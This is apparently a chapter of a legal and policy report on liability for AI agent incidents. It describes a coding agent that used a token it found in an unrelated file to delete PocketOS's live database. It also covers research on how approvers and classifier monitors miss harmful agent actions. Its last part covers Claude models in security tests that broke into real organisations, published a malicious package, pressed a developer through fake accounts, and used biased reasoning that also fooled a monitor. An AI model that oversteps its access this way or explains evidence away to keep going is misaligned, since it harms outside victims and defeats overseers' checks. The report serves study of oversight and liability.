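On this view, a supplier can't excuse a harmful act by pointing to a forged message. That makes sense for forgeries, since no one can rely on the forger to fix the problem. But the argument assumes that the recipient can refuse, and a language model can't reliably recognise what it should refuse. The supplier makes a more important choice earlier, when it decides what the agent may do after reading something untrustworthy. Published success rates for such attacks also make it hard for a supplier to claim that it couldn't have expected one. The EU's new product liability directive and California's AB 316 both bear on whether the attacker's crime nevertheless relieves the supplier of liability.

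Burgess also gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the system, and says terms and conditions can make the user responsible for safe use unless the provider's product has serious bugs. It is unclear how much this exception covers. An agent that accepts any stranger who copies its owner's name arguably has a serious bug, but its supplier could reply that the owner should have configured it properly. Ash's owner could have added a permanent ID to the instructions in a few minutes. The software's makers could have required every owner to do this during installation, which would have protected people who had never heard of the problem.

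## The PocketOS deletion: an unchecked assumption and the role of human approval

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of a real company, PocketOS. Unlike Ash, which researchers tricked in an experiment, this agent had not been lied to. It assumed that the deletion would affect only a test system, and no person had to approve the request. Experiments from 2026 show that human approval is an imperfect safeguard, because people who approve an agent's actions often let harmful ones through.

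### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The cloud company Railway hosted its data. On April 24, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6 (the model behind Doug and Mira), was doing a routine task as an agent in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

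The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not the one the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a block of disk storage. The deletion required an API token, which works as a password for software. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

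The agent sent a single request containing the token and the volume's ID. Nine seconds later, PocketOS's production database was gone. The backups PocketOS could see disappeared with it, and the newest copy it could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

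On Sunday, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in and the company restored the data within 30 minutes, as both sides confirmed to ABC News (Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

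### The unchecked assumption

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, fits what the agent did but is weak evidence of why, because a language model asked about an earlier action produces a plausible explanation and may have no reliable record of the cause. The deletion request, which is better evidence, identified the volume only by an ID that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production.

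The people involved had also made assumptions. Crane thought the token could only manage domains and that the backups would survive if the volume was deleted, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway had designed its API for people who already knew what they wanted to delete, and for the scripts they wrote.

Anthropic, the agent's developer, knew about this kind of behaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and searched through files for other tokens. Its examples of typical honest mistakes include assuming that a shared resource is only for testing. Anthropic had documented such overeager behaviour in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. That would make it hard to argue in a negligence claim that the deletion was unforeseeable.

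### The missing controls

Any one of several controls could have prevented the deletion or made it a minor nuisance.

| Control | What was in place | What a better version would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A line in the agent's instructions against destructive commands nobody had asked for | Held the request until a person agreed |
| Scoped credential | A token for the whole account | Refused any request unrelated to domains |
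| Reversible deletion | A 48-hour undo period in Railway's dashboard, but not in its API | Let PocketOS undo the deletion itself |
| Independent backup | Backups that the same request removed from view | Let PocketOS restore its data without waiting for Railway |

A *scoped credential* works only for certain tasks or systems. Crane complained that Railway had no such tokens. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one had not made the choice clear. Both have a point. The narrowest token Abdelwahab lists covers one environment of one project. That limit would have helped if the agent had found a token for staging. But a token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have to cover production, and the agent could still have used it to delete the database unless Railway also restricted what the token allowed there.

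With *reversible deletion*, the system hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway has since added the 48-hour period to its API and now delays deleting backups as well. This would have worked well for PocketOS, which noticed the loss within ten minutes, but would work less well for an archive that nobody opens for a month.

The instruction against destructive commands was the only one of these controls aimed directly at the agent, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Crane concluded that the host's own systems have to enforce such rules. The agent's mistake strengthens that argument, because an agent that believes it is working in staging will not think a rule to ask before changing production applies, while Railway's systems could distinguish the volumes.

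### Which actions should wait for a person

Asking for approval has a cost, since somebody has to stop and read the request while the agent waits. It is worth asking when that cost is smaller than the benefit:

benefit of asking = chance the action is wrong × chance the approver notices × loss if it goes ahead

The table uses invented figures. It assumes that the approver notices half of all mistakes and that reading a request takes two minutes, or $2 of working time.

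| Action | Chance it is wrong | Loss | Benefit of asking | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a live database for good | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | $2 |
| Delete it with a 48-hour undo period | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $0.50 | $2 |
| Edit a file in a test copy | 1 in 50 | $5 | $0.05 | $2 |
| Suspend a stolen password at 3 a.m. | 1 in 20 | $200 | $5 | $5,000, if a thief can use it until morning |

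Approval makes sense only for the permanent deletion. The undo period prevents most of the loss, so there is much less reason to ask. Of the four actions, suspending the password is the most likely to be a serious mistake for someone, such as an employee locked out overnight, but waiting does much more harm than the error, as it often does in automated trading.

Developers' preferences broadly match this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

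### What the approver needs to see

The request consisted of a web address, a token, the command "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers. If Cursor had shown it to Crane and waited for approval, Crane might have stopped at the word "delete". But someone who believed the agent was tidying up a test system could easily have approved it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set actions to be approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

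*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. For PocketOS, a useful prompt would have shown that the agent was about to permanently delete the live customer database and its backups, that its task was in staging, and that it was using a token created for web domains. The agent could not have written this prompt reliably, because it had the facts wrong. Railway would have had to supply the name of the environment and the warning about backups.

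People often approve actions they didn't ask for, even when the prompt describes them clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel, with prompts that described each action in plain language. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of those 238 requests, or 40%. Nearly a third of the approvals were for a harmless call to the airport. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of the requests, and 12 of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

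Another group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. No real money or files were at stake, which may have made people more relaxed, and Yan assigned some of the group without randomisation. Still, fatigue is unlikely to explain the result, because participants saw only 18 actions and the whole study took them about 11 minutes. Many people seem to approve an action because it looks helpful, without checking whether they requested it.

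### How closely people review

Fatigue makes human approval even less reliable. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

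Anthropic was promoting a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had less reason to be careful than Crane would have had, because they were not working on their own projects. That weaker motivation does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

There is similar evidence from records of real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for open-source projects. Over seven months, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Yu thinks habit under a growing workload is the more likely explanation. Better code could account for some of the change, but the reviewers' approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

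Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

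Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger. But users see a plan once, in ordinary language, when they have to think about the task anyway.

### Software that reviews the agent

Several companies now use a second model, called a classifier, to approve or block an agent's actions. In Anthropic's test with the paid testers, its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. In an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it missed 17%, but it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent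 to overwrite a project's history.

OpenAI's classifier has similar results. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior. In their illustration of its use at OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed permission to go outside a restricted area, and the classifier refused seven of those requests. The agent found a safer method for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead the classifier.

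University researchers found much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of actions that went beyond the user's authority. The 54% figure is based on only 24 actions.

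The results differ so much because the tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, while many of Yang and colleagues' cases looked ordinary, such as deleting a coworker's old test files when the user had not said whose files to delete. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read, so a checker could not have known to enforce it.

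When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of those same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. A more capable model did not make up for missing rules. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to judge the difficult cases, which the product treats as blocking them. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23. Clear rules helped the agents too, and none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 repeated tasks with the limits spelled out.

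A classifier would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion. It could have detected that the agent was using a token from an unrelated file to delete something nobody had mentioned, even though it could not have determined from the ID that the volume held live data. Crane could have improved the odds by writing that the agent must work only in staging, delete no volumes and use only the credentials supplied for the task. That would have required foreseeing the danger, and Crane didn't know that the token could delete anything.

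### How many harmful actions survive review

Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 100 times a day on 250 days a year, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 25 harmful requests among 25,000. The number that go ahead is:

25 × (1 − share of prompts read × share of dangers recognised)

A user who reads half the prompts and recognises 90% of the dangers in them stops 45% of harmful actions, so about 14 a year go ahead. The table compares this with the rates from Anthropic's test.

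| Reviewer | Share stopped | Harmful actions that go ahead each year |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 23.8 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 21.6 |
| User who reads half the prompts | 45% | 13.8 |
| User who reads them all | 90% | 2.5 |
| Classifier | 89% | 2.8 |
| Classifier and average tester together | 89.6% | 2.6 |

Adding the average tester to the classifier makes almost no difference. The testers caught 13.6% overall, but only six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. The commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot, so the two checks did not fail independently. Multiplying their failure rates would therefore overstate the protection, as it could in the invoice example.

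Asking less often would help more. Suppose the system asks only about irreversible actions, which come up five times a day and include 20 of the 25 harmful ones. With so few prompts, a user might read 80% of them and recognise 90% of the dangers in those, so 5.6 of the 20 harmful actions would go ahead. At the average tester's rate, 17.3 would. The other five harmful actions would go ahead without approval, but they can be reversed.

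Anthropic made its classifier the default for many users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Given how poorly its own testers did, that advice makes sense only if requests to approve such changes are rare enough that people will read them.

### A correct check that arrived too late

A reviewer who spots a mistake still has to stop the people or software acting on it. On October 20, 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student, Taki Allen, as possibly carrying a gun when he was holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software scans images from the school's cameras and alerts staff.

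The school system had a human check. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), trained safety staff review every alert and either validate it, in which case they call the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. That evening they got it right almost immediately. The Banner gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review it and cancel it |
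| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

Officers pointed guns at Allen and searched him. "Was I about to die?" he remembered wondering, in an interview that CNN quoted.

Fifteen people had received the alert, including the principal, who opened it from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text, which the principal noticed only after speaking to the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app so that they all see alerts in the same format, and that the school system review how many people receive them.

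Nobody had checked the alert when it went to people who could call the police, and the later cancellation did not withdraw it. The school system could have sent the alert only to the reviewers for the first two minutes, then to everyone else if they validated it or failed to respond. Two minutes is a long time if there really is a gunman, but here the check took no longer than that, and the principal did not act on the alert for 13 minutes. In an approval system for agents, the reviewer's decision must likewise control the action. If a manager's refusal is only emailed while the payment system continues on its own schedule, the payment still goes through.

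### Who pays for the lost weekend

Railway restored PocketOS's data, so the remaining harm was mainly lost staff time, disrupted business and disordered billing records that Crane expected would take weeks to sort out. Crane said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

PocketOS may have to bear most of the loss under its contracts. Standard terms for software and cloud services usually exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap any other liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. To use invented figures, suppose the weekend cost PocketOS $40,000, and it paid $100 a month for hosting and $40 a month for its coding tool. With such caps, it could recover at most $1,680 from the two suppliers, or about 4% of its loss. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic.

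Some courts refuse to enforce a liability cap if the supplier was grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary mistake. PocketOS could point out that Railway offered an undo period in its dashboard but left it out of the API. Railway would have a strong reply, because PocketOS ran the agent and stored the token where the agent could find it. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions.

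The rental firms' contracts are with PocketOS. If PocketOS promised them compensation for lost service, it could owe them far more than it can recover from its suppliers. Before giving an agent access to live systems, a company should compare what it has promised its customers with what its suppliers have promised it.

The AI industry's best-known *indemnities*, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal claims, would not help a rental firm with missing bookings. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced them for business customers in 2023, and they cover claims that a model or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Supplier contracts also often require the customer to indemnify the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use of the service. If a rental firm sued Railway, such a clause could require PocketOS to pay.

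General liability policies cover injury and damage to physical property, but the standard American wording states that electronic data is not physical property, so a deleted database falls outside such a policy even without an AI exclusion. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the US industry. These exclusions matter more for an agent like Ash, because general liability policies normally cover libel. A business whose agent emailed a false accusation might have been insured until its insurer added the exclusion.

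Claims by the rental firms would more likely fall under professional liability insurance, which covers a company whose services fail its customers. For this type of policy, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. Under that exclusion, PocketOS would have to pay the claims itself, even if the agent's mistake was only one of several causes.

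Cyber insurance is the most promising, because it often pays for restoring data and for income lost in the meantime. However, some policies cover only intrusions, and this incident didn't involve one. Others include system failures, but an insurer could argue that nothing failed, because the token was valid and Railway's API did what it was built to do. A company that uses agents should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers destructive mistakes by its own software, and check how many hours an outage must last before the policy pays.

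## Claude's intrusions during security tests: agents told that real systems were simulated

The PocketOS agent guessed that it was working in a test system. In 2026, Anthropic's testers told several versions of Claude that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The testers believed this too, but it was false, and the agents broke into the systems of real organisations through a connection nobody had noticed. Because the testers didn't mean to deceive the agents, the intrusions are hard to treat as crimes. Two US senators have proposed a law that would make the companies behind such agents liable.

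### The four incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to an intrusion.

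All six were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, had based the exercises on fictional companies. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the agent could look. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the machines were online. The models also ran without the safeguards that stop Anthropic's released products from helping hackers, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

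The first search missed a set of runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. On September 9, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

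| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Copied login details and several hundred database records; in one run, deleted a user's account | In that run, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of Python code | Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
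| An unreleased research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it searched nearby addresses for another | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable and could not quit | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

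In July, Anthropic considered the first of these the most harmful. Luck probably limited the damage from the PyPI package, since Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to examine them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion.

The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task as soon as it found that the exercise had become impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it attacked someone else's machine.

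### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

Anthropic's July report treated the intrusions mainly as an operational failure, in which the testers had the facts wrong and the agents did what they were asked. According to the report, the models wrongly but "arguably reasonably" believed that the systems were simulated, because the prompt described a simulation, such exercises often contain realistic details, and the task was to attack something.

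By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had identified two faults in the models, in addition to the security failure. The September report calls them *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, meaning that it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

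A false statement from a trusted source should carry less weight as evidence against it builds up. Suppose an agent starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because its testers said so. It then sees five independent signs that it is on the real internet, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:243, a probability of about 29%.

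Researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the plan to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. When it published the package, almost none did, although it had by then seen far more of the real internet.

Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly outside the run. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each result in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems showed a date in 2026, although that date was correct.

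### Replaying the runs with different evidence

To find out what would have changed the models' behaviour, Anthropic used *resampling*. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. They compared the edited and unedited versions to see how often the model went ahead in each.

| Model | What researchers added | What the model did |
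|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the internet was real | Noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but left the exercise about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live and not simulated | Never published the package by the original route; looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | Stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
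| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with the company's site in 67% of replays, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from its operator forbidding access | Never engaged |

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake from Mythos 5. It usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. More proof that the company was real therefore made no difference, but a sign that it had not given permission did. Checking whether the target was real would not have caught this error. The testers needed to tell the agent which systems it had permission to attack, or block its access to all others.

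The reminder's effect fades, which is a problem for any safeguard that exists only in an agent's instructions. If three turns can weaken an instruction this much, a sentence at the start of the prompt can't be the main protection in runs like these, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and, in Mythos 5's case, included nearly 1,900 actions.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they added an instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

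An agent can have a reason to stop even when it thinks a system is probably simulated. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target belonged to a real outsider. When researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%. If the action would do $100,000 of damage to a real target (an invented figure), a 2% chance that the target is real makes the expected damage $2,000, while the agent could gain only the solution to an exercise.

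Each replay in these experiments starts after the model has made some bad decisions, which may encourage more. Another Claude model simulated outside systems' responses in the longer replays, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic has more confidence in the comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It also examined Mythos 5's internals for signs of unstated doubt that the systems were simulated, and found only weak ones.

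Biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. In a test, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's repeated references to a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When researchers hid the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The search of 481 million transcripts also relied on Claude as a reviewer, so it may have missed other incidents for the same reason.

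### How newer models behaved

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise with no permitted solution. An automated tester ran it against eight models and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

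The newer models did better than Mythos 5 but no better than some older models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted harmfully in only 21% and 22% of runs, even though Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems. A low rate of harmful runs in this simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to connect to the internet.

The percentages may also be too high. The automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear limits. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. This behaviour would be harmless if models could always tell simulated targets from real ones, but the four incidents show that they can't.

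A British test suggests that the false statement about internet access wasn't the only cause of the intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better, but disagree about whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

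Most of the evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in how they look. In September it signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with the investigators. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and based only on a risk report Anthropic wrote in August.

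### Whose intent counts in computer-crime law

The main US computer-crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law in the Comet case. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Its offences covering damage also require a person to have deliberately gained access or knowingly sent out harmful code.

The agents obtained information without authorisation in all four incidents. Software can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person had criminal intent. Anthropic's testers and Irregular intended an agent to break into computers, but only into computers built for that purpose. If a company hired a human security expert and mistakenly gave them the address of a stranger's server, the expert's honest belief that the client owned it would be a strong defence. The person who wrote down the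 wrong address would also have a strong defence.

The law also has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through someone innocent. If a thief persuades a child to carry a stranger's suitcase out of a station, the law treats the thief as having taken it. The doctrine would fit well if someone misled an agent on purpose. A criminal who tells an agent that a real bank is a simulation, so that it will attack the bank, has the necessary intent and can't escape liability by using the agent. In the four incidents, though, the people behind the agents were as misinformed as the agents.

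The best-known American case on self-directing software supports the same distinction. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crippled thousands of computers. He had not meant to do such damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. Anthropic's testers did not intend Claude to enter computers they had no right to use.

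The two companies could still face liability if they had suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out, which American courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. Anthropic says neither company knew of the open connection before Anthropic's review. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on July 23, the day it found signs of internet access. A company that kept running a test after such a discovery would find it much harder to argue that the next intrusion was an accident.

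A prosecutor might argue that the agent's written reasoning counts as the company's knowledge. A court might accept this in a contract dispute like Quoine, but the argument is weaker in criminal law, where a company's guilty intent normally comes from a human employee. Accepting it would also, perversely, make the company legally safer with the model that was better at explaining evidence away. Mythos 5 usually wrote that everything was simulated, while Opus 4.7 plainly wrote that its target was real.

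Victims can also sue under the statute, but they too have to show that somebody violated it, and the statute expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. Otherwise, they would have to sue for ordinary negligence, which, as with Mango Markets, may not cover purely financial losses, including most of the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing passwords.

### The tester, the evaluation partner and the developer

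Three roles contributed to the intrusions, and Anthropic filled two of them.

| Role | Who | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Anthropic | The prompt, the safeguards and the monitoring of runs | Confirm that there was no internet access before saying so; list the permitted targets; provide a way to quit that worked |
| Evaluation partner | Irregular | The test environment and the fictional companies | Close the connection; avoid a company name that matched a real website |
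| Developer | Anthropic | How the model responds to conflicting evidence | Train it to stop when a task has no legitimate solution |

The tester has the weakest excuse because it made a statement to the agent about the test environment without checking it, and had removed other protections in reliance on that statement. Anthropic itself said that measures such as checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented the incidents. These are ordinary precautions for software designed to break into computers, and a court would probably expect them.

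Irregular's share of the liability depends on its agreement with Anthropic, which neither company has made public. After the July report, Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). If the contract required sealed machines, Anthropic may be able to recover from Irregular some of what it pays to victims. The victims weren't parties to the contract, so it couldn't limit what they claim from either company.

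The developer's responsibility is harder to judge because it depends on a training decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its task, and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it although it had scored slightly worse on safety tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

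A claimant's lawyer would argue that Anthropic chose convenience over safety. Anthropic answers that it had little evidence at the time that the exercises helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The difference in safety scores was also within the normal range between training runs. This is a reasonable defence for the first incident of this kind, but it won't work for the next one, because the company has now published evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning.

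Anthropic said it was fixing the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible engineering practice, but not a legal admission that Irregular did nothing wrong. American courts generally don't let claimants use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. This rule may not protect a published report on what went wrong.

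In the British test, the tester and the developer were separate organizations. AISI could not claim it was unaware of the internet connection, because it had chosen to provide one. Anthropic could point out that AISI controlled the test and that the usual safeguards were off. But a developer that supplies a model for dangerous tests should expect testers to make mistakes, so Anthropic would not necessarily escape a negligence claim.

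### The Hawley-Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

*Operators* are roughly the deployers. In the four incidents, the operators would be Anthropic, as the tester, and possibly Irregular, since Anthropic's partners help run some tests. Including operators prevents a company from blaming a model it bought from someone else.

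Developers would be liable as well. This matters most when a customer runs the agent, as AISI did, because a victim may never find out who instructed the agent but can often find out which company made the model.

*Criminal liability* would be a major change if it applied to accidents. How far it reached would depend on the state of mind that prosecutors had to prove:

| What prosecutors would have to prove | Result for testers who didn't know of the connection |
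|---|---|
| They meant the agent to enter a real organisation's system | Not guilty, much as under present law |
| They knew of a serious risk that it would, and ignored it | Guilty only if somebody had received a warning |
| They failed to take reasonable care | Probably guilty, given the checks they missed |
| Only that the intrusion happened | Guilty |

Civil liability would help the organisations whose systems the agents entered more than criminal liability would, because it could make someone pay for repairs. With a clear right to sue, they would not have to prove a guilty mind and might also avoid the uncertainty over financial losses. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley has also called for product-liability standards for AI developers. Such standards would shift attention from what the testers knew to whether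 the model was defective.

In Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties make the main argument for the bill: civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. This argument is strong for precautions that cost little compared with the harm, such as checking a connection. It is weaker for failures that no one yet knows how to prevent through training, although a penalty might persuade a company to postpone the test.

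Criminal liability could also discourage companies from looking for past intrusions. Anthropic found these by searching its own records, and at least two of the victims had not noticed them by then. If employees could go to prison over any intrusion their company found, its lawyers might advise against searching. Lower penalties for companies that promptly report their own incidents would reduce this problem, as would a duty to keep and review records.

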